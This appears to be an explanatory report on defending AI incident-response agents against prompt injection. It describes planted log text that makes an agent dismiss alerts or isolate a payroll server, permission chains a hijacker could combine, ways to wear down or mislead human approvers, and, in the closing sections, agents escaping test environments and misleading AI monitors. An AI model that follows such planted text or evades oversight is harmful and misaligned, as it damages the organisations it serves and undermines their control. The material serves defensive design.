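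A model without tools can still cause harmful actions if other software acts on its output. Suppose a SOAR playbook closes every alert that the model labels benign. An attacker who plants a false note in a browser-name field could then get an alert closed, even though the model has no permission to close alerts. The company may describe the model as advisory, but no person reviews its label before the playbook acts.

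The risk is greatest for an AI response agent, a language-model system that investigates alerts and can call tools to act on them. Tenet's targets were mostly general coding agents that their users had connected to logs and cloud services. A product designed for incident response may have stricter controls, but it also has more dangerous tools, such as those that isolate computers and disable accounts. Investigating alerts also requires it to read attackers' text every day.

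An attacker might also use planted text to make harmless activity look dangerous. Pandey and Bhujang measured only attacks that the model dismissed. To trigger a fixed rule, an attacker has to produce the evidence it checks for, such as ten wrong passwords, but with an AI response agent the attacker could also try to supply an explanation, such as a forged finding that the payroll server is spreading malware. If the agent accepted the finding and had permission to isolate servers, the attacker could take the payroll server offline without logging in to it.

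## Limiting what a hijacked AI response agent can do

A company cannot be sure that its AI response agent will reject every forged finding, but it can decide which permissions the agent holds, how often the agent may use them and who else has to approve its actions.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) also think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on the current class of language models. They therefore look for ways to build a safe system around a model that an attacker can fool.

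### Whose rights the agent uses

Commercial AI response agents differ in how much authority they have. The agents in Cloudflare's managed security service only pass recommendations to human analysts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. To shut an intruder out of a stolen account, such an agent needs permission to disable the account or end its sessions. Nobody knows in advance which account an intruder will steal, so the permission has to cover nearly all of them.

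Some response products require much broader permissions. To disable an account, for example, Expel's automation needs permissions that also allow running scripts on the customer's machines. An AI agent with the same permissions could run scripts there if it followed a planted instruction.

An agent can act under its own identity or under an employee's login, which usually lets it do everything the employee can. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call the resulting danger the "hijacked authorized agent" in *Attestation is All You Need*. They study supercomputing centres, where a researcher who works on three projects may launch an agent to analyse data from one of them. The agent can read the files of all three, and the login and permission checks allow this because the researcher is entitled to that access. If a senior analyst is allowed to open live response sessions on domain controllers, an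 agent that uses the analyst's login to summarise a phishing report may be able to open them too.

If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it fewer rights than any analyst has and can switch it off without locking out an employee. It can also tell from the logs which actions were the agent's. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five other agencies released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. According to TechInformed, the agencies want operators to keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each identity to authorised roles and refuse any agent or key not in the registry. They also want agents and services to prove their identities to each other on every call. These checks could stop a thief who has copied only a token, as the Drift thieves did, but not someone who has hijacked the real agent, because that agent is in the registry.

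One agent may have several identities, such as a service account for the EDR console, an API key for the firewall and an employee's delegated token for email. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends listing them all in advance. Otherwise, responders may disable the account that carries the agent's name and leave the other credentials working.

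### Rights that separate teams used to hold

In many companies, one team can search mailboxes, another can disable accounts and a third manages the network. Connecting one agent to all of their tools gives it a combination of permissions that nobody in the company had before.

| Rights the agent holds | What a hijacker can do by combining them |
|---|---|
| Read any mailbox; open web pages | Copy confidential messages into requests to the attacker's website |
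| Read any mailbox; fill in web forms | Request a password reset from an outside service, read the emailed link and take over an account that nobody connected to the agent |
| Read support tickets; run scripts | Find a password in an old ticket and use it to log in elsewhere |
| Disable accounts; isolate computers | Lock the security team out of both its accounts and its laptops |

A SOAR platform also stores many credentials in one place, but its playbooks use them in the order that staff specified. Staff would have no reason to write a playbook that requests a password reset from the payroll provider and then searches for the reset email. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so an attacker can plant text that suggests a sequence nobody at the company has considered.

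Dividing rights among employees made it harder for an intruder to get all of them. As a rough calculation, suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of taking over each of three employees' accounts. If the chances are independent, the intruder has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting all three. If one agent holds the same rights and is no easier to hijack than one employee's account, the chance is 1 in 20. Real accounts are not fully independent, because the same help desk may reset all three passwords, so 1 in 8,000 is too optimistic, but the gap would still be large.

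Splitting the work among several agents restores some of the separation, as long as they can't pass instructions to one another. Li and colleagues describe two hijacked agents working together, where one leaves sensitive data in a shared folder and the other picks it up and sends it out. Each agent's behavior looks harmless by itself, so the researchers' system raises an alert when one agent reads from a location where another has recently written. Agents in a security team routinely pass findings to each other, so a similar rule would need to distinguish ordinary handovers from suspicious ones.

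### The case for giving an agent the job

Giving an agent response authority could arguably make a company safer. Suppose 12 analysts share the night shifts, and each has standing privilege to isolate any computer, disable accounts and open live response sessions. An intruder who steals any one of their logins gets all of those rights. The company could instead remove the analysts' standing rights, give an agent permission to isolate laptops and end sessions, and keep two emergency accounts for everything else.

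The agent would have narrower rights than each analyst had before. Scattered Spider could not call the help desk, pretend to be the agent and get its login codes moved to another phone. The agent would also work nights and weekends.

An AI response agent could also leave fuller records than a human analyst. Software can save every alert the agent read and every command it sent, whereas analysts rarely write down which log entries led to a decision. The agent's own explanation of a decision is less trustworthy than these records, because a misled model can give a plausible reason for a bad action.

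A company gets this benefit only to the extent that it removes the analysts' rights. If it leaves the 12 accounts as they were, it has added a thirteenth target, and one that reads attackers' text every day. Anyone who can edit the agent's instructions or connect new tools to it also gains power over whatever it controls, by the same chain-of-control rule that applies to EDR administrators.

Some tasks do not need an agent. In the May guidance, ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and its co-authors advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, a fixed playbook is enough to end a session that appears on a list of stolen sessions. An agent is easier to justify for decisions that require reading and comparing evidence.

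### Keeping the reader away from the tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. A security team can't follow this rule completely in incident response, because alerts contain untrusted input and a response agent's purpose is to act on them. But the team can greatly reduce what the input can trigger.

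One of their six designs, the dual LLM pattern, which they credit to Willison, uses two language models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads the text. When the quarantined model finds the name of an infected computer in a log, ordinary software between the two models stores the name under a label such as "computer 1". The privileged model can then call a tool to isolate computer 1 without reading the name or the text around it.

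A planted order to change the company's DNS would therefore never reach the model that has tools. The attacker might still persuade the quarantined model to report the payroll server as the infected computer, and the software would pass that name on. It is safer to take the computer's identity from the EDR product's record of the alert than from a model's reading of the log.

This arrangement makes the privileged model poor at investigating. An experienced analyst often changes direction because of an odd file name or activity at a strange time of day, and the privileged model receives neither detail. The company could let the quarantined model report more, but every free-text sentence it passes on could carry planted text to the privileged model.

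The map-reduce pattern is stricter. A separate model examines each item and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no, and ordinary software or another model combines the answers. If an attacker plants text in 10 of 500 log entries, the other 490 verdicts are unaffected. The pattern helps little if the attacker wrote all the entries that matter. It can also miss an attack visible only when entries are read together, such as one password tried against 2,000 accounts, unless the software that combines the answers checks for such attacks.

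### Fixed actions and fixed plans

The action-selector pattern limits the model to choosing from a list of predefined actions. An analyst could type "cut off Maria's laptop", and the model would select the right action and specify the computer. Because the model never sees the results of its actions, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the pattern immune to instructions planted in those results. For the same reason, the pattern is nearly useless for investigation.

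A response agent that does read alerts can still be restricted to a list of actions. The company might let it "isolate one laptop for four hours" and "end one user's sessions", but give it no general command for running scripts. Even an attacker with full control of the model could not use those two actions to wipe a disk or create an administrator account. The drawback is that the agent has to wait for a person when an infection needs a repair that nobody foresaw.

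With the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a series of steps before it reads anything untrusted. For a suspicious program, the plan might be to list the running programs, compare the file with known malware and isolate the laptop if it matches. Planted text can't add a step, though it may still change the contents of one. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a malicious calendar entry cannot make an assistant email a stranger, but it can rewrite the message that the assistant sends to the user's boss.

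Investigations rarely follow a plan written in advance. If the list of running programs points to a second infected laptop, the agent's plan has no step for examining it. The company could let the agent write a new plan, but the agent would already have read the attacker's text, so the protection would be lost. Ordinary software could instead start a fresh agent for the second laptop and give it only the laptop's identity.

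The code-then-execute pattern replaces the plan with a short program, which can call tools and pass untrusted text to models without tool access. It has the same weakness, because planted text can still corrupt the program's data. The last pattern, context minimization, protects against instructions hidden in the user's own question. For example, an analyst may paste in part of a phishing email without noticing that it contains an instruction. The system turns the question into a database search, then removes the question before the model writes its answer, so the pasted instruction cannot affect the answer.

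### A check outside the model

A company can write limits into the agent's instructions, for example by telling it never to isolate a server. Steve Wilson, who runs AI and product at the security company Exabeam, calls such rules "suggestions to the model, not enforceable security controls" (quoted in Churchill, 2026, *The firewall blocked the attack*). Churchill's company runs its own agents and uses checks written in ordinary code, which the agents' arguments cannot change.

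Suppose a laptop raises an alert, and a planted note in the log blames the payroll server. A check outside the model could work as follows:

1. The agent submits a request with the action, the target and the number of the alert. It has no credential for the EDR console, so it cannot isolate anything directly.
2. The checking software retrieves the alert from the EDR product and ignores the agent's description of it.
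3. It compares the target with the computer that raised the alert. The payroll server did not raise this one, so the software refuses the request.
4. If the target had matched, the software would still have checked the list of protected machines and the hourly limit.
5. It records the request and the outcome where the agent cannot change them.

The check will sometimes refuse a correct request. For example, an alert on a laptop may be the first sign that a server is infected, and the agent would have to pass that case to a person. But a refused request can also be a sign that the agent has been hijacked. If it suddenly asks to isolate a machine unrelated to the alert, someone should look at what it has been reading.

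Li and colleagues built a more elaborate system of this kind, AEGIS, for supercomputing clusters. Each agent starts with a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools its task requires and limits how much data it may move. A monitor on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system, so the monitor does not rely on the agent's account of its actions. A central program compares these records with the profile. AEGIS slows the agent down for a minor violation. For more serious ones, it withdraws access to files or suspends the job, and for the worst, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

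In the researchers' tests, the profiles alone caught 75% of the attacks. Adding a search for known attack patterns raised this to 100%, with no false alarms on the harmless work they tried. The researchers designed both the system and the attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well AEGIS would stop attackers who have studied it. The 75% figure is probably more useful for planning, because new attacks won't match known patterns.

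The approach may be weaker for incident response. A supercomputing agent that opens another project's files has clearly left its task, but isolating computers is part of a response agent's job. A profile that permits isolation would allow malicious orders as well as correct ones unless it also specifies which computers the agent may isolate. AEGIS can use a language model to write the profile from a description of the task. For a response agent, that would be risky if the description included text from the alert, because an attacker could use that text to influence the profile.

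### Rights issued for one action

Once the check has approved a request, some program needs a credential to carry it out. If the agent holds a permanent credential, anyone who steals it can bypass the check. The company can instead use a broker, a small program that issues a token for a single approved action. For example, a token might let its holder isolate one named laptop within the next 60 seconds. A thief who copied that token could use it only to isolate that laptop, which the check had already approved.

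This works only if the connected product can issue such a narrow token. If its smallest permission covers every computer, the broker has to hold that permission and send the command itself. An intruder could then attack the broker, but planted text can't manipulate it because it doesn't read logs or interpret prose. The broker can also be much simpler than the agent. If its permissions extend to a domain controller, the company would have to protect the broker as carefully as the domain controller itself.

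Single-use rights also don't stop the agent from acting on a bad decision that passes the check. If a healthy laptop raises an alert and the agent wrongly requests a token to isolate it, the broker will issue a valid one.

### Twenty isolations an hour

An hourly limit on the agent's actions caps the damage from bad decisions that get past the other controls. Suppose a company with 10,000 computers lets its agent isolate 20 an hour, and staff take three hours to notice a hijacking and stop it. The hijacker can isolate at most 60 computers, or 0.6%. Without a limit, the hijacker could isolate all 10,000 in under two hours, like the thief with the stolen automation account.

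The same limit applies during a real attack, so if malware has infected 500 computers, the agent needs 25 hours to isolate them. Even if it used a full hour's allowance at once, it could isolate only 20 computers in the half-hour that the engineering firm had in 2023, and the malware would keep spreading from the other 480.

| Isolations allowed per hour | Computers a hijacker isolates in three hours | Time to contain 500 infected computers |
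|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 (0.6%) | 25 hours |
| 100 | 300 (3%) | 5 hours |
| 500 | 1,500 (15%) | 1 hour |

In every row, the number of computers lost to the hijacker multiplied by the hours needed to contain the outbreak is 1,500, which is 500 infected machines times three hours of undetected hijacking. Changing the limit therefore reduces one harm by increasing the other. Stopping the hijacker sooner can reduce both. If staff could do it in 30 minutes, the company could allow 120 isolations an hour, still lose no more than 60 computers to a hijacker, and contain the outbreak in a little over four hours.

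Pressure to raise the limits is growing. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reports that CISA has issued new guidance in response to more widespread attacks that use AI. A limit that suited a human intruder's pace may be too low for an attacker whose own agents work on many machines at once.

The number of computers isolated is also a crude measure of damage, because losing 60 well-chosen servers could stop the company, while losing 60 laptops would be an inconvenience. A much lower limit makes sense for servers, perhaps two an hour, with a higher one for laptops. Releasing computers from isolation needs a limit too, because a hijacker could use the agent to free infected machines.

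The way isolations are counted can weaken the limit. If each copy of the agent has its own allowance, a hijacker who can start 10 copies gets 200 isolations an hour. If the count restarts on the hour, a hijacker active from 1:50 to 4:50 can use four hourly allowances and isolate 80 computers instead of 60. The count should cover all the agent's copies and the previous 60 minutes, and the agent should not be able to alter the software that keeps it.

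### An emergency override for two people

A company can keep the low limit for ordinary nights and let two people lift it during an outbreak. If reaching both of them takes 15 minutes, and the EDR system then accepts 100 orders a minute, all 500 infected computers are isolated after 20 minutes instead of 25 hours.

The two people should approve a specific list of computers and an end time for the permission. Ordinary software can then work through the list, so the agent's limit never changes. Switching off the limit instead would be dangerous, because an attacker could fake an outbreak to get it lifted and then use the hijacked agent without restraint.

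Requiring two people to approve an action protects against one stolen account or one hasty decision, but much less against false evidence if both read the same summary. One of them could check several of the listed computers directly in the EDR console, or call an employee who is using one. Checking five machines might take a few minutes, which is minor compared with the disruption of isolating 500 healthy ones.

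A hijacker may try to prevent the override, or any attempt to stop the agent, by isolating the two people's laptops and disabling their accounts. Those devices and accounts should be on the agent's protected list, and the company needs another way to respond if an intruder takes over one of them. The company also needs deputies for both people, since the override will fail if either is unreachable.

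### When the approver approves the wrong thing

Churchill suggests letting agents read logs, compare alerts and draft timelines on their own, while people approve changes that are hard to reverse, such as changes to DNS or user privileges. This approval step would have stopped the DNS change in Tenet's demonstration if the person had understood what they were approving.

The person approving the agent's action may know only what the agent has told them. If planted text has led the agent to conclude that the payroll server is spreading malware, its request will probably include a clear and urgent explanation. The approver sees that the explanation supports the action and agrees to it. The attacker's text has then misled both the agent and the approver, and the log shows that a human approved the action.

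Approval can also become a habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, each takes 30 seconds to review, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The approver would spend an hour and forty minutes a day on reviews and see a harmful request about once every five days. Many people would start to approve requests faster, and the agent's good record would seem to justify it.

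A hijacked agent can also keep asking for approval, as the intruder at Uber did. It could resubmit a rejected request with a better explanation or wait for the next shift. The checking software can prevent this by refusing the same action on the same target for several hours after a rejection, and by showing the new approver that a colleague has already rejected it.

Approval offers no protection if the agent can approve its own requests. This could happen by accident if the agent uses the login of an analyst who is also an approver. The company should require a separate login for approvals, on a device the agent can't control. It also helps to prevent people from approving their own requests, as Intune's multi-admin approval does, and to apply the same rule to anyone whose rights the agent is using.

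### Evidence that the agent must not touch

To make a real decision, the approver needs some information that has not passed through the model:

- the exact command, with every target, as the software will run it
- the original alert and log entries, which ordinary software has fetched from the systems that recorded them
- a mark on each field that an outsider could have written, such as the browser name
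- the target's purpose and owner, from the company's own inventory
- what will stop working, and how to undo the action

The marks matter because original text can deceive people too. A supposed note from a colleague looks fake when it is labeled as text from the visitor's browser. The display should also make hidden characters visible and show long fields in full. Otherwise, an attacker could hide the part that would expose the attack.

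There may be too many log entries for anyone to read. If the agent chooses which ones to show, it can leave out those that contradict its request without altering any. The software should instead select entries by a fixed rule, such as everything the target recorded in the 10 minutes before the alert. This will include some irrelevant entries and may miss an important older one, so the approver must also be able to search the original logs.

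The agent's summary is still useful and should stay visible. It should appear below the evidence so that the approver can form an opinion before reading it. The approval should apply only to the command on the screen. If the agent changes even one target afterwards, the software should require a new approval.

### Stopping the agent: the October 2026 practices

Three US agencies published advice on stopping AI agents after a summer in which models from several developers escaped from their test environments and broke into real organisations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The NSA (2026)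 urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them, particularly network defenders.

The practices only partly fit a hijacked response agent. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. In a footnote, the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction, and so do not consider them the primary cause of a control incident. The NSA's announcement describes these incidents more loosely, as actions outside the user's intent, which would seem to cover a hijacking. A company under attack has no reason to settle this question before stopping the agent, and it may not know for days whether planted text was responsible.

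NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, covers both attacks on AI systems and unintended actions by those systems. It lists updating NIST's general incident response guide as future work.

The October text recommends that organisations limit an agent to the information, systems and tools its task requires. It also recommends restricting the agent's network connections to an approved list where possible, and sending them through a monitored gateway. It calls for mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", and for a written policy that sets out the response to defined situations, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically.

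Stopping the agent's program does not revoke its access. Any token the attacker has copied will still work, and commands the agent has already sent to the EDR console may still run. Responders therefore need to block the agent at the gateway, revoke every credential on the kind of list that Saul recommends, and cancel any pending commands. Rehearsing these steps is worthwhile because the attacker may have taken an API key that responders would otherwise forget to revoke.

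The fifth practice is to "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", and the sixth is to "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". The agencies want organisations to consult the practices continuously, so the numbering doesn't mean that evidence always comes before shutdown. If a response agent is isolating servers, responders should block its access first, which destroys no evidence. They can then save the text in the agent's context, its tool calls and the replies before they end the program. The context may exist only in the program's memory, and without it investigators may never find the planted instruction.

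The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which an organisation discards after each task. Discarding it removes anything an attacker has left behind, but can also remove the evidence. A company that follows this advice should therefore copy the records to separate storage while the agent is working.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want policies on when to take a model or test offline, and more executive involvement in decisions to pause or restart a project. If an agent can isolate a company's servers, the analyst on duty should be able to stop it immediately, without waiting for an executive. The executive's agreement is more useful before the restart.

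Johnson adds that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that the leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because people cannot read so much data. Planted text that misleads the agent may also mislead a monitoring model that reads the same log, but it would not affect a fixed rule that stops the agent after five refused requests.

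An attacker may want the agent stopped if nothing else responds to attacks at night. Saul suggests working out beforehand what a company can isolate without breaking production, and what it would lose by doing nothing. A few fixed playbooks, with their own credentials, could keep blocking the most obvious attacks while the agent is off.

The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. For a hijacked agent, this must cover the logs it will read next, because the planted entry is still there. An agent that resumes where it left off may read the entry and repeat the attack. The company should keep the original entry as evidence but exclude it from what the agent receives.

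The agencies also recommend drills. A company could plant a harmless instruction in its own logs, such as a request to isolate a spare laptop, and time how long staff take to notice and cut off the agent. If that takes three hours, a hijacked agent allowed 20 isolations an hour could isolate 60 machines before staff stopped it.
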